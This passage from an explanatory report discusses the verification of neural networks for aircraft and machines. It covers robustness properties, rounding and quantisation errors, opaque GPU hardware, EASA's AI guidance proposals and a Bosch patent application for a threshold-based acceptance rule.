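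ISO/IEC also distinguish local from global robustness. A local property might be that a given car image is still classified as a car when rotated by any angle up to 5 degrees. A global property holds for all possible inputs. Local proofs for a thousand test images therefore support claim 4 only near those images.

The report by Cima and colleagues covers precision and deployment in more detail, though it is not binding guidance. It lists the order of floating-point operations as one reason a model may give different results after it is transferred to an aircraft. Another reason is that the training software is very complex and partly secret. In April 2021, TensorFlow alone had more than 9,500 C++ source files.

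The report also warns about quantisation, the conversion of a network to short integers. A common method divides each value by a scale s and rounds to the nearest integer. For n-bit integers and values between α and β,

s = (β − α) / (2ⁿ − 1).

For values between −1 and 1 and 8 bits, the step size s is about 0.0078, so rounding changes a value by at most 0.0039. If the system later meets an input that produces 1.5, the program replaces it with 1, an error of 0.5. Engineers often set the range limits α and β from values observed on sample data, so the small error limit holds only while new inputs produce values within that range. Cima and colleagues advise including quantisation in the training, so that the later evaluation applies to the quantised model.

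An appendix explains why Daedalean prefers programmable chips to graphics processors for aircraft. Software for graphics processors often tries several versions of an operation and keeps the fastest, and manufacturers keep much of the hardware's behaviour a trade secret. One AMD chip family needs about 650 kilobytes of internal control code that outsiders cannot inspect. Even after signing confidentiality agreements, Daedalean could not get enough information for more than a basic safety analysis. On such hardware, claim 2 depends on assumptions that the engineer cannot check.

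The analysis tool itself also needs scrutiny. The aviation software standard that the report cites requires formal qualification for a tool if it replaces or automates a required check and nobody verifies its output. A program that calculates rounding bounds for an aircraft could need this qualification. One way to reduce the burden would be for the program to produce a proof certificate that a small independent checker can confirm.

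EASA's newer documents are still proposals. In November 2025 it published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07) for comment. EASA presents them as its response to the EU AI Act's requirements and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. In June 2026 it released a third version of its guidance, the first to cover systems that work without a human present, and accepted comments on it until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

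A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September lists questions that authorities should ask companies seeking approval. They include how the company verified the model's performance and robustness, whether the tests cover abnormal and borderline conditions, how the evidence connects to the safety assessment, and how the company will notice declining performance or unexpected behaviour in operation. None of the questions mentions rounding or number formats. A numerical analysis could help answer the robustness question, but it would leave most of the others unanswered. EASA also wants the amount of evidence to match the risk, so a strict rounding bound makes more sense for a system that acts on its own than for one that sorts maintenance reports.

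### A pass-or-fail rule

US patent application 17/658,843, from the German company Bosch, proposes a simple rule for turning such evidence into a decision. Under this rule, a network may go into a machine only if a measure of its "susceptibility to error" is below a threshold. Prosecution Insights' *Device and in Particular Computer-Implemented Method for Verification* (2026) reproduces the examiner's decision, which describes how the method works.

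1. The engineer chooses a test point, an input for which the correct value is known.
2. The network calculates a value for another input.
3. The engineer uses the test point to find a reference for that value.
4. The difference between the network's value and the reference determines the measure of susceptibility to error.
5. If the measure is below the threshold, the network goes into the machine. Otherwise it does not.

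The method assumes that the true function is bounded or has a Lipschitz constant, for example because a physical quantity in the machine can change only so fast. One known value then limits the values around it. Suppose a motor's temperature is 60 degrees at 1,000 rpm and changes by at most 0.02 degrees per rpm. At 1,050 rpm, it must be between 59 and 61 degrees. If the network's estimate is 64, it is wrong by at least 3 degrees, even though nobody measured the temperature at that speed.

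Other versions of the method divide the possible inputs into regions and determine the measure for each region, or estimate the probability that a region contains an input whose deviation is too large. If 1,000 random inputs from a region all pass, an engineer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the inputs in that region would fail.

In 2026, the patent examiner rejected all 12 claims in a non-final decision, mainly because comparing a calculated number with a threshold is an abstract idea. The examiner also objected that the main claim does not state how to determine the susceptibility technically. The decision was about patent law, so it is not evidence about whether the rule would make machines safer.

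An advantage of the proposal as a safety rule is that engineers can set the threshold before they know whether their network will pass. Its measure compares the network with the real quantity, not with an exact calculation of the same network, so it is evidence for claim 4 but not for claim 3. The rule does not include a method for choosing the threshold, though for a controller, engineers can get it from a safety proof.

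The engineer also applies the rule before installing the network in the machine, which may round differently from the computer that ran the check. If the threshold is 3 degrees and the measured deviation is 2.9, a rounding difference of 0.2 could take the deployed network over the threshold. The engineer can prevent this by adding a bound on the rounding difference to the measured deviation and comparing the total with the threshold.
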